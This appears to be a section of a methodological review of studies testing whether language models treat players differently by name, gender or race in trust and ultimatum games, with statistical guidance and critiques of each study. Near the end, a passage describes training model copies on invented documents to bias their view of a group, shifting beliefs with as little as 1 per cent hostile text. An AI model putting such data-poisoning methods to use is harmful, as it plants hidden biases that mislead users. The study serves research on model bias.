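amount = average for the trustee's group + investor's effect + trustee's effect + remainder

The group averages are fixed effects, the quantities the researcher wants to know. The effects of individual names are random effects, which means that the analysis treats the names as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much they vary. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the analysis takes one line:

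`amount ~ gender * race + (1 | investor) + (1 | trustee)`

The first part specifies the main effects of gender and race and their interaction. Each bracketed term lets the average amount vary by name. The effect of gender may also vary by investor, and replacing `(1 | investor)` with `(1 + gender | investor)` allows for that. If the same surnames appear with both titles, the researcher can make the same change to the term for the trustee's surname.

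A simpler method gives nearly the same answer when every trustee plays the same number of games. The researcher averages each trustee's 16 amounts, which leaves 17 numbers per group, and compares the groups with an ordinary t-test. If the groups have matched surnames, a better method is to subtract Mr. Koch's average from Ms. Koch's, do the same for every other surname, and test whether the 17 differences average zero. This cancels out any effect of the surname alone.

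Sampling answers adds another source of noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of about $3, as in the first example, about 230 answers per trustee would reduce the sampling noise to the size of the uncertainty in the second row of the table. Beyond that point, money is better spent on new surnames than on more answers.

Wei and colleagues chose the 17 names that each model linked most strongly to a race, so even a correct analysis with random effects extends only to similar names. A researcher who cares only about those 17 names doesn't need a significance test, because the expected amounts are calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so the gap between the two lists has no sampling error.

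### Effect sizes and dollars

Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Wei and colleagues report a d of 1.63 for the gap among Hispanic trustees. A d can be large because the gap is large or because the amounts within each group hardly vary. A d of 1.63 would mean a gap of about 33 cents if the standard deviation were 20 cents, but only about 8 cents if it were 5 cents.

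Expected amounts vary little because each one averages over every answer the model might give, so the same gap between groups produces a larger d. If two groups of names differed by 40 cents, as Ms. Baker and Ms. Diallo do, and the expected amounts within each group had a standard deviation of 20 cents, d would be 2.0. If the researcher sampled single answers instead, the standard deviation would be about $3 and d would be 0.13, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

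So a d from expected amounts is not comparable with a d from an experiment on people, where each person makes one decision. In Feldman and colleagues' Israeli Trust Game, individual amounts had a standard deviation of about 2.6 shekels out of 10, much closer to that of the sampled answers. Gaps in dollars, or in percentages of the starting sum, are easier to compare because they don't depend on how the researcher reads out the answer. For example, a 40-cent gap is always 4 per cent of $10.

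### Many comparisons

Ten groups of trustees make 45 pairs to compare. If the model treated all ten groups alike, about two of the 45 comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Testing several models, investors and prompts multiplies the number of false positives.

The best protection against false positives is to choose one or two main comparisons before running the games. For the other comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Wei and colleagues compared men and women within each of the five races and required p to be below 0.01, the corrected threshold for five tests at the 5 per cent level. Repeating those tests for all five of their models would make 25 tests and lower the threshold to 0.002.

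Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 5, the second with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. If the five values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, the first passes because it is below 0.01. The second is above 0.0125, so the procedure stops with one significant result, although three of the values are below 0.05.

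Neither method can correct p-values that come from treating repeated names as independent. Those p-values are too small, often by a factor of thousands, and dividing the threshold by five won't make up for it.

The gender gap can be significant among Hispanic trustees (p = 0.004) but not among Black trustees (p = 0.06) even if the two gaps are almost the same size. Showing that the gaps differ requires a test of the interaction, which measures the difference between them. A non-significant result also does not show that a gap is absent. A 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 4 cents rules out a gap of any practical size, whereas one from −40 to 60 cents is compatible with a large gap in either direction.

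### What to report

Other researchers can check a name test and compare it with their own if the paper includes:

- the exact version of each model, the date of the test, and the system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting
- the full text of every prompt, including any words the researcher put at the start of the reply
- the method of reading answers, with the number of answers per name if the researcher sampled them, or the tokens that counted as each amount if not
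- the validity rate, or the share of refusals and unreadable answers, for each group
- how the researcher read $10 and any other amount of more than one token
- every name, with its average amount and the number of games it appeared in
- each gap in dollars, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated names
- the number of comparisons the researcher made, and which of them the researcher chose in advance.

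## What games with named or gendered players have found

Language models have often treated women more favourably than men in these games, but the difference is large in some models and close to zero in others. Race has also affected the amounts. Most of the figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for current ones.

### Offers between men and women

In 2023, Aher and colleagues had five OpenAI models predict how people would respond to offers in the ultimatum game. In a typical prompt, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4 of it, and the model predicts whether Ms. Huang will accept. The researchers paired each of 500 surnames with five others, one from each racial group. They gave every pair all four combinations of "Mr." and "Ms.", which made 10,000 pairs of names.

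The most capable of the five models, text-davinci-002, predicted that people would almost always accept half of the money or more and rarely accept $1 or nothing, which is close to what people do. The smaller models predicted much the same acceptance rate whatever the offer, so they apparently could not simulate how people play the game.

In text-davinci-002, the names affected acceptance rates consistently across offers from $1 to $4. Pairs of names with an unusually high acceptance rate at $1 usually had one at $4 too, and the correlations between offers were above 0.9.

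Much of this came from gender. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 per cent of the time. The acceptance rates for the two kinds of pair hardly overlapped. Both kinds used the same surnames, so surnames can't explain the gap.

Aher and colleagues note that the result fits the "chivalry hypothesis", which predicts that men accept offers more readily from a female partner. But the comparison changes both players' titles at once, so the result could also mean that men accept low offers more readily from anyone, or that players of both genders are more lenient towards women.

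The pairs with matching titles help to separate these explanations. Two men and two women had similar acceptance rates. If that shared rate was about 20 per cent, only men facing women would stand out, as the chivalry hypothesis predicts. If it was about 40 per cent, the results would fit two separate tendencies of 20 percentage points each: men accept more often, and everyone accepts more often from women. Aher and colleagues state the average rates only for the mixed pairs.

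Human experiments don't consistently show a gender difference in this game, so a 40-point gap probably exaggerates any real difference. The gap also doesn't measure trust, because a responder knows exactly what they will receive if they accept.

### Surnames in the Trust Game

Wei and colleagues adapted the test to the Trust Game in 2024. Phi-2 produced quite different results when the investors were White men than when they were Asian women.

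| Investors | Effect | F | F ÷ 16 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | trustee's race | 64.48 | 4.03 | 8.7% |
| White men | trustee's gender | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| White men | interaction | 9.32 | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Asian women | trustee's race | 31.47 | 1.97 | 4.4% |
| Asian women | trustee's gender | 472.4 | 29.5 | 14.8% |
| Asian women | interaction | 24.63 | 1.54 | 3.5% |

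The last two columns are calculated from the published F values. Dividing F by 16 is the worst-case correction for repeated names. The corrected F must exceed about 3.9 for gender, and about 2.4 for race and for the interaction, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The share of variation excludes variation due to the other two effects.

Two results pass even this strict test: the effect of race when the investors were White men, and the effect of gender when they were Asian women. The other three effects that Wei and colleagues report as significant might be real, but could also come from the particular surnames on the lists.

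With White male investors, the trustee's gender made no difference overall because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Phi-2 predicted that these investors would give more to Hispanic women than to Hispanic men, but less to White women than to White men. Predicted amounts were slightly higher for women among Asian, Black and Native American trustees, but none of those gaps was significant. Wei and colleagues' summary, that White men give more to women except when the women are White, overstates how general the pattern is.

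The gender gap among White trustees must have been fairly large. Each race had the same number of games and the average gap was almost exactly zero, so White men's advantage was about as big as the other four gaps combined. The White men and White women had mostly different surnames, though, which may explain some of that advantage.

Asian female investors sent more to women than to men in all five racial groups. The gap was widest for Hispanic trustees (Cohen's d = 1.63) and averaged about 0.83 standard deviations over all races.

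### How large the gaps were in dollars

Wei and colleagues plot the average amount for each race, but they don't give the averages or say which race received the most. Their F values still limit how large the racial gaps could be, because F depends on how far apart the five averages are relative to the variation within each group.

With White male investors, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated races must be between 0.63 and 0.97 standard deviations. The gap is largest if one race is far ahead, one is far behind and three are in the middle, and smallest if the races form two clusters.

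Converting this to dollars requires the standard deviation within a group. Wei and colleagues print 14 sample amounts that Phi-2 predicted Mr. Burns and Mr. Bean would give to Black women. The standard deviation of these amounts is 21 cents. If other groups vary about as much, the largest racial gap was between 13 and 21 cents out of $10, and the gender gap with Asian female investors was about 18 cents.

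Phi-2's gaps were small, at around 2 per cent of the starting sum, compared with 12 to 24 per cent in the human experiments in Georgia, Belgium and Israel. The investor's surname mattered about as much as the trustee's race or gender. In the sample, Mr. Burns gave 24 cents more than Mr. Bean on average, though both were White men.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, using only White male investors. In all ten groups of trustees, Llama 2's average rose from $4–5 to $7–8 with instruction tuning. Mistral's fell from $4–5 to $1–2, although misreading "10" as "1" could have produced that drop.

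The trustee's gender and race had significant effects in all four models (p < 0.001). Wei and colleagues conclude that name-based bias survives instruction tuning. That may be right, but this threshold is easy to pass with 2,720 games. An F of about 11 is enough for gender, and dividing 11 by 16 gives a value well within the range of chance. Without the F values or the dollar gaps, readers also can't tell whether tuning made the bias larger or smaller.

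The gender gap varied by race in the base version of Llama 2 (F = 4.96) but not in the chat version (F = 1.06). However, the base version's F was too small to remain significant after correcting for repeated names, so there may have been no real pattern for tuning to remove.

### Stating the trustee's gender

Xie and colleagues used first-person prompts with personas and described the trustee as a "male player" or "female player" instead of giving a name. They tested GPT-4 and several versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier. Most of the models sent more to women.

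GPT-4 sent about $6.90 on average when the prompt didn't mention gender. It sent 55 cents more to a female player and 21 cents less to a male player. The gap of 76 cents, or 7.6 per cent of the $10, is roughly four times the estimate for Phi-2 with Asian female investors.

The comparison with a trustee of unstated gender suggests that GPT-4 mostly favoured women and penalised men only a little. But the sample was small, with 53 personas in each version, and Xie and colleagues don't report a significance test for the gender gap. Another of their results allows a rough test. When the trustee could not return anything, the average amount GPT-4 sent fell by 60 cents to $6.30, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 36 cents for a difference between two versions of the game.

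If the gendered versions varied by a similar amount, the 76-cent gap would be just over twice its standard error, which is barely significant. Neither the 55-cent rise nor the 21-cent fall would be significant on its own. GPT-4 probably sent more to women than to men, but the data don't show how much of the gap came from favouring women and how much from penalising men.

These results also can't show that GPT-4 trusted women more. GPT-4 sent $6.30 even in the dictator game, where the recipient can't return anything, so most of what it sent in the ordinary game did not depend on trusting the recipient. In the human experiment that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, people sent $6.00 in the ordinary game and $3.60 in the dictator game. GPT-4 might have sent women more out of generosity, and a dictator game with gendered recipients would have tested this.

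Xie and colleagues also ran versions that stated the trustee's race and concluded that the models' trust was biased by race. As in the Wei study, a plot shows the racial differences, but the text doesn't give the amounts.

Averaging over all 53 personas may also hide differences between them. The personas included a female software engineer in New York and a Hispanic male chef in Miami. Phi-2 favoured women overall with only one of the two groups of investors, so separate results for GPT-4's male and female personas would have been useful.

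### Weaker gender effects in later tests

Later experiments mostly found smaller differences. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play both roles in the ultimatum game. They gave the players a male identity (Joseph, he/him) or a female one (Kelly, she/her). The sum to divide ranged from 2 to 10 units, and they ran each version 100 times.

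Gemma's average offer was between 46 and 48 per cent in every combination of genders. Its offers varied somewhat more when the responder was female, with a standard deviation of 7.7 per cent compared with 6.0 per cent for male responders. Male responders accepted more than half the time once the offer reached about 1.52 units, and female responders did so at 1.46.

These thresholds show the opposite pattern to the results of Aher and colleagues, whose simulated men were more willing than women to accept a low offer in mixed pairs. But the difference, 0.06 units, is tiny. Corazzini and colleagues call the gender effects "modest but significant" without reporting a test of them. They also used only one name for each gender, so even a reliable difference could be due to the names Joseph and Kelly rather than to gender.

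The researchers also estimated how strongly Gemma avoided having less than the other player (α) and having more (β). People usually mind having less than the other player more than they mind having more, with α around 0.6 to 1.0 and β around 0.2 to 0.3. Gemma showed the reverse, with an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54. Female proposers had a slightly lower α and a slightly higher β than male ones, which would make them a little more concerned for the other player.

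The estimates are too rough to support such a fine distinction. A responder with an α of 0.45 would refuse any offer below about $2.40 out of $10, yet Gemma accepted nearly every positive offer.

Corazzini and colleagues tested a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, only in a gambling game with no other player. The estimates for Joseph and Kelly were almost identical. The researchers suggest that gender matters in social situations and not in impersonal ones, but they used a different model for each game, so the different results could equally be due to differences between Gemma and Qwen.

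Giving Qwen an identity seems to have mattered more than whether that identity was male or female. Without an identity, its estimated loss aversion was 1.54, so a loss counted about one and a half times as much as an equal gain. With either Joseph or Kelly, the estimate was 0.80, so losses counted less than gains. The model of Qwen's choices fitted poorly where losses were involved, but a shift this large is another reason to be careful when comparing named players with a nameless baseline.

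Two studies looked at games of deception, where the outcome depends on whom the other players suspect. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reports win rates from 14,000 rounds of Mini-Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden mafioso.

| Name | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bob | 55.96% |
| Alice | 55.55% |
| Charlie | 54.16% |
| Diana | 53.76% |

Players with male names won 0.4 percentage points more often than those with female names, which the paper calls a mild gender bias. The uncertainty in that difference is about 0.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Bob won 1.8 points more often than Charlie, and Alice won 1.8 points more often than Diana, so the choice of name within a gender mattered far more than gender.

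*Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) reports a stronger effect in Werewolf, a similar game. The models' decisions changed with the other players' stated gender, and the pattern was much the same when first names replaced the gender labels. A model can therefore respond to gender even when the prompt doesn't mention it, at least in a game where it must decide whom to suspect.

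### How to measure the return a model expects

All the Trust Game results so far concern the investor. Yan and colleagues instead estimated what share of the tripled money 20 language models expect a trustee to return. In their method, iterated in-context learning, a model reads the results of five games, predicts the next return ratio, and then reads five new games simulated from its own prediction.

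Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains of 30 rounds from each of nine starting ratios between 0.1 and 0.9, which gave 270 chains and 8,100 answers for each model. In every round, the simulated investors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. These amounts are tripled, so the trustees receive $75 in total, and each of those dollars goes back with a probability equal to the current ratio.

The method works because each answer combines what the model has just read with what it already expected. In the mathematical version, the model's expectation acts like extra money it has seen trustees handle before. If m is the return ratio it expects and k is the number of dollars that expectation is worth, then

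new estimate = (km + dollars returned) ÷ (k + 75)

Suppose k is 25 and m is 0.37. Each new estimate is then, on average, three quarters of the previous ratio plus one quarter of 0.37. A chain that starts at 0.90 averages 0.77 after one round, 0.40 after ten and 0.37 after twenty. By then the starting ratio has almost no influence, and the average reflects the model's own expectation.

The average of the model's answers is more trustworthy than their spread. Yan and colleagues treat the whole range of answers as the model's prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence), which would be correct if each answer were a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. But the model is prompted for a prediction, and if it always gave its best estimate, the range would be narrower. In the example above, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with about 0.09 for the prior.

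### What models expect trustees to return

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human figures, which have a mean return ratio of 0.372. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give. Predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two separate peaks, as if the models were sometimes predicting for one kind of trustee and sometimes for another, so an average would not represent either peak.

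Yan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's similarity to humans and its capability, as measured by an instruction-following test and by LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark were somewhat closer to humans (p = 0.039), but that result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three benchmarks tested.

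GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own decisions as a trustee only slightly better than the human distribution did. The typical error in the return ratio was 0.119 using the model's expectations and 0.127 using the human distribution. Those decisions therefore provide little evidence about whether the method captures anything specific to the model.

When Yan and colleagues gave the investor different identities, GPT-4.1's average estimate of the repayment ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447. They suggest that the differences may reflect how much people trust each person, for example Malala Yousafzai more than Mark Zuckerberg. But GPT-4.1 was estimating how much others would repay the investor, not how trustworthy the investor is.

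To explain the differences, they drew on a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly by warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability). They wrote four descriptions of investors with high or low levels of each, and fitted an equation to GPT-4.1's answers:

return ratio = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC

W and C are 1 when warmth or competence is high and 0 when it is low.

| Investor | Expected return ratio | Investor's result per dollar sent |
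|---|---|---|
| neither warm nor competent | 0.184 | loses 45 cents |
| competent only | 0.201 | loses 40 cents |
| warm only | 0.345 | gains 4 cents |
| warm and competent | 0.448 | gains 34 cents |

Competence barely raises the return ratio for an investor who seems cold, but raises it by about ten percentage points for one who seems warm. GPT-4.1 rated Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, for which the equation gives a return ratio of about 0.30. It rated Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90, which gives about 0.43.

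Across all the personas, the equation accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1's estimates. This is good evidence that the estimates depend largely on something like warmth. GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the return ratios, so the result is not evidence that people would repay Musk less than Gandhi.

The equation could also predict the effect of a surname. Suppose GPT-4.1 rated both Ms. Baker and Ms. Diallo at 0.7 for competence, but rated Ms. Baker 0.1 higher for warmth. The expected return ratio would be 0.022 higher for Ms. Baker, or 33 cents on the $15 that a trustee receives from a $5 investment. Yan and colleagues didn't test ordinary names, and their personas are much more vivid than a surname, so the real effect could be smaller.

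### The trustee's own decision

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) had models play both investor and trustee in the Trust Game, so they decided how much to return rather than predicting it. Their profiles were based on real people's survey answers. The amounts sent and returned both varied between models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, trustees returned more dollars when they received more, but the return ratio rose and fell without a steady trend.

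In those games, the profile described the player the model was acting as, and the other player was anonymous. These games can show whether a model portrays rich and poor trustees differently, but not whether a trustee treats Ms. Baker and Ms. Diallo differently after each has sent the same amount.

None of these experiments tested whether the investor's surname changes how much the trustee returns. This is a serious gap because native Dutch trustees returned less to immigrants. To test this, a researcher could simply tell the model that Ms. Diallo has sent it $5, which has become $15, ask how many dollars it returns, and then repeat the game with other surnames.

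### When expectations don't explain the amount sent

A model may send one person less than another while expecting the same return from both. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found this in an experiment without names or demographic groups. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The documents described these users as mainly trying to help others for one copy, and as mainly trying to exploit others for another.

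The researchers then had both copies play the Trust Game as the investor. The prompt described the trustee as a person, an AI-assistant user or an AI agent, and some versions included a record of the trustee's earlier games. In a separate question, the researchers asked the model to estimate how much it would get back if it sent all $10.

The copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to a person whose record showed ten games with generous returns, but only $3.70 to an AI user with the same record. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. Both copies expected about $15 back from the AI user, so a difference in expected returns can't explain why the first copy sent it about $4.90 less than the second did.

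This looks more like taste-based than belief-based discrimination, but it could also be an aversion to betrayal, which another result supports. When the record showed ten games with poor returns, the copy trained on exploitative users sent a person only 8 cents. The same copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, even though the other player still kept whatever the device didn't return. The copy apparently sent so little to a person because that person would decide the return, rather than because it might lose the money or the other player might keep it.

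Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The copy trained on helpful users sent an unfamiliar person $3.40, and the copy trained on exploitative users sent $1.10. Expectations again didn't explain the difference, since the more generous copy expected slightly less back ($12.60 compared with $13.20). The device made less difference in OLMo, where the copy trained on exploitative users sent it $3.50 and sent a person with the same poor record $1.50.

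The experiment also shows one way a gap between groups can arise. The researchers changed only the description of a group's motives in the training documents, and the models then treated that group differently. The models' stated beliefs shifted even when hostile documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text. Text that often links certain surnames with crime or dishonesty might have a similar effect, but the experiment's documents all gave the same view of the group, while ordinary text about a surname is far more mixed.

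### Where the results agree and clash

The main gender results are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | Model | Cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aher and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | titles of both players | men accept $2 from women 60% of the time, women accept it from men 20% |
| Wei and colleagues | Phi-2, White male investors | trustee's title | no overall gap |
| Wei and colleagues | Phi-2, Asian female investors | trustee's title | women receive more, by roughly 18 cents |
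| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | trustee's stated gender | women receive 76 cents more |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma-7B | first name and pronouns | offers of 46 to 48% in every pairing |

When language models send different amounts to men and women in the Trust Game, they usually send more to women. The clearest exception is Phi-2's games between White male investors and White trustees. In experiments with people, revealing the other player's gender has no detectable effect on average, so the models' pattern is not simply a copy of human behaviour. A researcher who used GPT-4 to simulate human investors would probably have overstated how much more people send to women.

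It is harder to say why the gap was so much bigger in GPT-4 than in Phi-2. GPT-4 is a far more capable model, but Xie and colleagues also stated the trustee's gender outright, asked the model to decide in the first person, and didn't make the trustee poorer than the investor. Any of these could have widened the gap. Running one model with both prompts, or adding titles and surnames to the Xie prompt, would narrow down the explanation.

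Wei and colleagues found significant effects of race in all five of their models, and Xie and colleagues also report racial bias. But neither paper describes the size or direction of the gaps in its text, and only Phi-2's result with White male investors has an F value large enough to remain significant after the correction for repeated names. This is reasonable evidence that race affected one small model's predictions, but it doesn't establish that language models in general send less to any particular group.

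Every dollar figure in the table comes from a model released in 2023 or earlier. The 2026 experiments used newer models, but Yan and colleagues varied occupations and famous people, and Kumar and colleagues varied whether the trustee used AI. *An Evaluation of Biases Held by ChatGPT, Gemini, and Humans* (Tymczyszyn, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, returned to race and gender by having ChatGPT, Gemini and human participants allocate hypothetical money to players who varied in both. The abstract doesn't give the results, but the design includes a human benchmark from the same game with the same trustees, which the earlier model studies lacked.

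## Checking whether the bias appears outside the game

A difference of a few cents in an imaginary game matters mainly if the same model would also treat people differently when it advises on loans, jobs or childcare. Researchers have tested models on more realistic decisions, and have also tested whether names change their responses in other games and judgement tasks. But the studies used different models, cues and prompts, so their link to the Trust Game is indirect.

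### Loans, donations and babysitters

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 people on five decisions. In the April 2026 revision, the decisions are how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's new charity, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, and how far to trust a senior manager on a scale from 1 to 5.

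The prompts stated the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), but gave no name. They also described the person as high or low in each of competence, benevolence and integrity, which made 144 possible descriptions. Each model judged every description 12 times in each of the five scenarios, making 43,200 simulations across all models. In every conversation, the model first gave an opinion, then an amount, and finally rated the person's character in a 17-item questionnaire. About 200 human participants per scenario answered the same questions, each about a single description.

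The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) a man received than a woman with the same character ratings. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Loan | Donation | Trip (days) | Babysitting (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +$5,415* | −$26 | −1.5 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +$2,676* | $0 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | +$7,302* | +$356* | −1.4* | −0.16* |
| Gemini Flash | +$1,912* | −$67* | −11.7* | −0.10 |
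| Gemini Pro | +$7,684* | −$4 | −1.1* | −0.03 |
| People | −$4,270 | −$984 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

All five models lent men more than women, by about $5,000 on average. They also lent Jewish friends between $1,700 and $13,900 more than Christian ones, although GPT-5's difference of $3,000 was not significant. GPT-5 lent Muslims $6,200 less than Christians, and GPT-4o mini lent them $5,000 less. Age mattered more than gender in every model. A 60-year-old received $10,800 to $34,700 more than a 20-year-old, though age might reasonably count as a sign of business experience.

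The loan results don't include the average loan, so these gaps can't be turned into percentages, but they can be compared with the effect of competence. In GPT-5, one extra point for competence on the five-point scale added $16,500 to the loan, and being a man added about the same amount as a third of a point. In Gemini Pro, being a man added the same amount as 0.7 points.

The gender gap hardly carried over to the other decisions. None of the models trusted male and female managers differently, and the largest gap in babysitting time was about ten minutes. But in the trip scenario, three models chose significantly shorter trips with a male instructor, with a difference of nearly 12 days in Gemini Flash, although Lerman and Dover describe this scenario as having little demographic bias too.

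A loan resembles the investor's choice in the Trust Game, because the lender gets money back only if the borrower repays. A donation is closer to a dictator game. GPT-5 lent Muslims less than Christians but donated $113 more to them, which looks more like a low expectation of repayment than dislike. The comparison is loose, however, because the friend decides how to spend the charity's money, so donating also takes some trust.

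Models that treated men and women differently in the Trust Game usually sent more to women, but all five models in the loan scenario favoured men. The experiments used different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but anyone who had used the game to predict bias in the loan scenario would have got its direction wrong.

### Weaknesses in the loan results

The scenarios are harder to compare because Lerman and Dover used several versions of Gemini, as they say in a footnote. The loan, donation and trip results come from Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the manager results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. For Google's models, the lack of bias in the manager scenario could come from the newer models rather than the different decision. The three OpenAI models don't have this problem, and they show the same contrast between loans and managers.

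The gender gaps also depend on the models' own ratings of the person's character, because the analysis compares men and women with equal ratings. If a model lent women less because it rated them as less competent, the $5,000 gap would leave out that part of the difference. Men and women had the same descriptions equally often, so comparing their average loans would give the whole gap. The models also rated each person after naming an amount in the same conversation, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that this could inflate the link between character and trust.

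The study's conclusion that the models are more biased than people rests on thin evidence. The human gender gap in loans was $4,270 in favour of women, nearly as large as the models' average gap in favour of men. The human gap was not statistically significant, which means its margin of error was at least as large as the gap itself. The margin was wide because there were only 201 human answers, compared with more than 1,700 from each model, and people's answers varied more. The experiment shows that the models' gaps are consistent, but it does not show that people's gaps are smaller.

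Lerman and Dover add that other wordings might produce different results. They used a single template for each scenario, so the 1,728 runs per model precisely measure how the model responds to that template, but not how it would respond to another.

### A name test that found almost nothing

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured models' patience with money. The model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. If a model starts choosing to wait when the sum offered in a year reaches about $112, its implied interest rate is roughly 11 per cent. A higher rate means less patience.

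To test whether the wording mattered, they added a sentence giving the user's name. The 36 names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's well-known 2004 hiring experiment, with nine each suggesting White women, White men, Black women and Black men. They tested six models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

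Differences between models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the scores, and differences between names for 0.31 per cent, which is no more than chance would produce. That calculation would miss a name that raised the score in one model and lowered it in another, so the comparisons within each model are more informative. No model showed a difference by race, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed one by gender. Its average rate was 13.0 per cent for women and 12.3 per cent for men, compared with 12.0 per cent without a name.

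Fish and colleagues note that this matches a survey in which women were less patient than men. It could also be a false positive, since 12 tests (two comparisons in each of six models) have nearly an even chance of producing at least one.

The paper gives the wait as one month in one place and one year in another, but the difference between women and men is tiny either way. If the wait was a year, the amount Gemini treats as equal to $100 now would be about $113.90 for a woman and $113.10 for a man. If it was a month, the two amounts would differ by about 6 cents.

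This result doesn't rule out a gap in trust, because the name belongs to the user, not to someone the user has to rely on. An investor who expects less back from Ms. Diallo has a reason to send her less. But the later payment in the patience test is certain whoever the user is, so a model could consider some groups less trustworthy and still give every user the same advice.

The null result also suggests that adding a name doesn't generally change these models' answers. If the same names produced a gap in a Trust Game, that gap would be harder to dismiss as the ordinary effect of changing a word in the prompt.

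### Judging and playing with named people

Names had more effect when models judged how one person treated another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short stories in which one person helps another or refuses to. They told each model whether its earlier opinion of the person asking for help was good or bad, then asked it to call the potential helper "good" or "bad". They used 16 first names, each suggesting a gender and one of four regions: the West, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa.

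Averaged over the models, the chance of a "good" verdict differed by up to almost 10 per cent depending on the gender or region the names suggested. The models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman. When both people were the same gender, the verdicts were close to the overall average. The differences by region were also larger when the two people seemed to come from different regions.

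The names mattered most when the person refused to help. Nineteen of the 21 models almost always approved of someone who helped a well-regarded person, so the name could make almost no difference. The models disagreed much more about refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. In those cases, the details of the story changed the chance of approval by almost 40 per cent, far more than the names did.

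These figures are based on only two names for each combination of gender and region, and Pires and colleagues report averages over all the models without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. They also left out answers they could not read as "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, and models gave unusable answers more often for some names than for others, so leaving those answers out could have widened or narrowed the gaps.

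*Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* reports larger effects in Werewolf, where players try to identify hidden enemies. One model, GLM-3, played all seven roles in 96 games with stated genders and 70 with first names. The researchers returned to the same point in a game, added or removed the gender, and recorded whether the model's decision changed. The decision changed more than half the time in most roles.

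That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often GLM-3's decision would change if it were asked the identical question twice. A changed decision also doesn't necessarily disadvantage anyone. Overall, the special roles targeted men and women about equally often, although the werewolves killed women more often than men and the Guard protected men more often than women.

When players were given first names, men and women were about equally persuasive overall, and larger differences appeared only in particular roles. Each game had one Guard and seven randomly assigned names, so each name was the Guard in only about ten games, and the low win rate of Guards called Kenneth could easily be bad luck.

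The 14,000 rounds of Mini-Mafia are much better evidence on this point, and in them men's and women's names did about equally well. The best and worst names differed by only 2.2 percentage points, while *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* reports that speaking last raised the detective's win rate by 7.1 points and the mafioso's by 6.0. The win rates pool ten models, however, so a bias in one of them could have disappeared in the average.

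### What separates the positive results from the null ones

Stating a person's identity probably makes a difference easier to detect than implying it with a name. The loan scenario, which stated gender and religion, produced the clearest gaps, while the clearest null result came from using names. But Pires and colleagues found differences with names alone, so stating identity isn't necessary to detect them. The strength of the cue may matter more for race than for gender. In the advice experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised a user with a Black name as Black at most 36 per cent of the time. If a model's bias depended on recognising the group, a $5,000 gap with stated race would shrink to $1,800 or less with such names.

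GPT-5 lent men $5,400 more in the loan scenario but showed no gender difference in the patience test, so newer models don't explain why the results differ. Money doesn't explain it either, since the patience test was about money and showed almost no differences, while the stories about helping showed differences even when no money was involved.

A model can also show bias without comparing two people. In the loan scenario, it saw only one person per conversation and still gave men more. Comparison may widen a gap, though, since the verdicts in the helping stories shifted most when the two people differed in gender or region.

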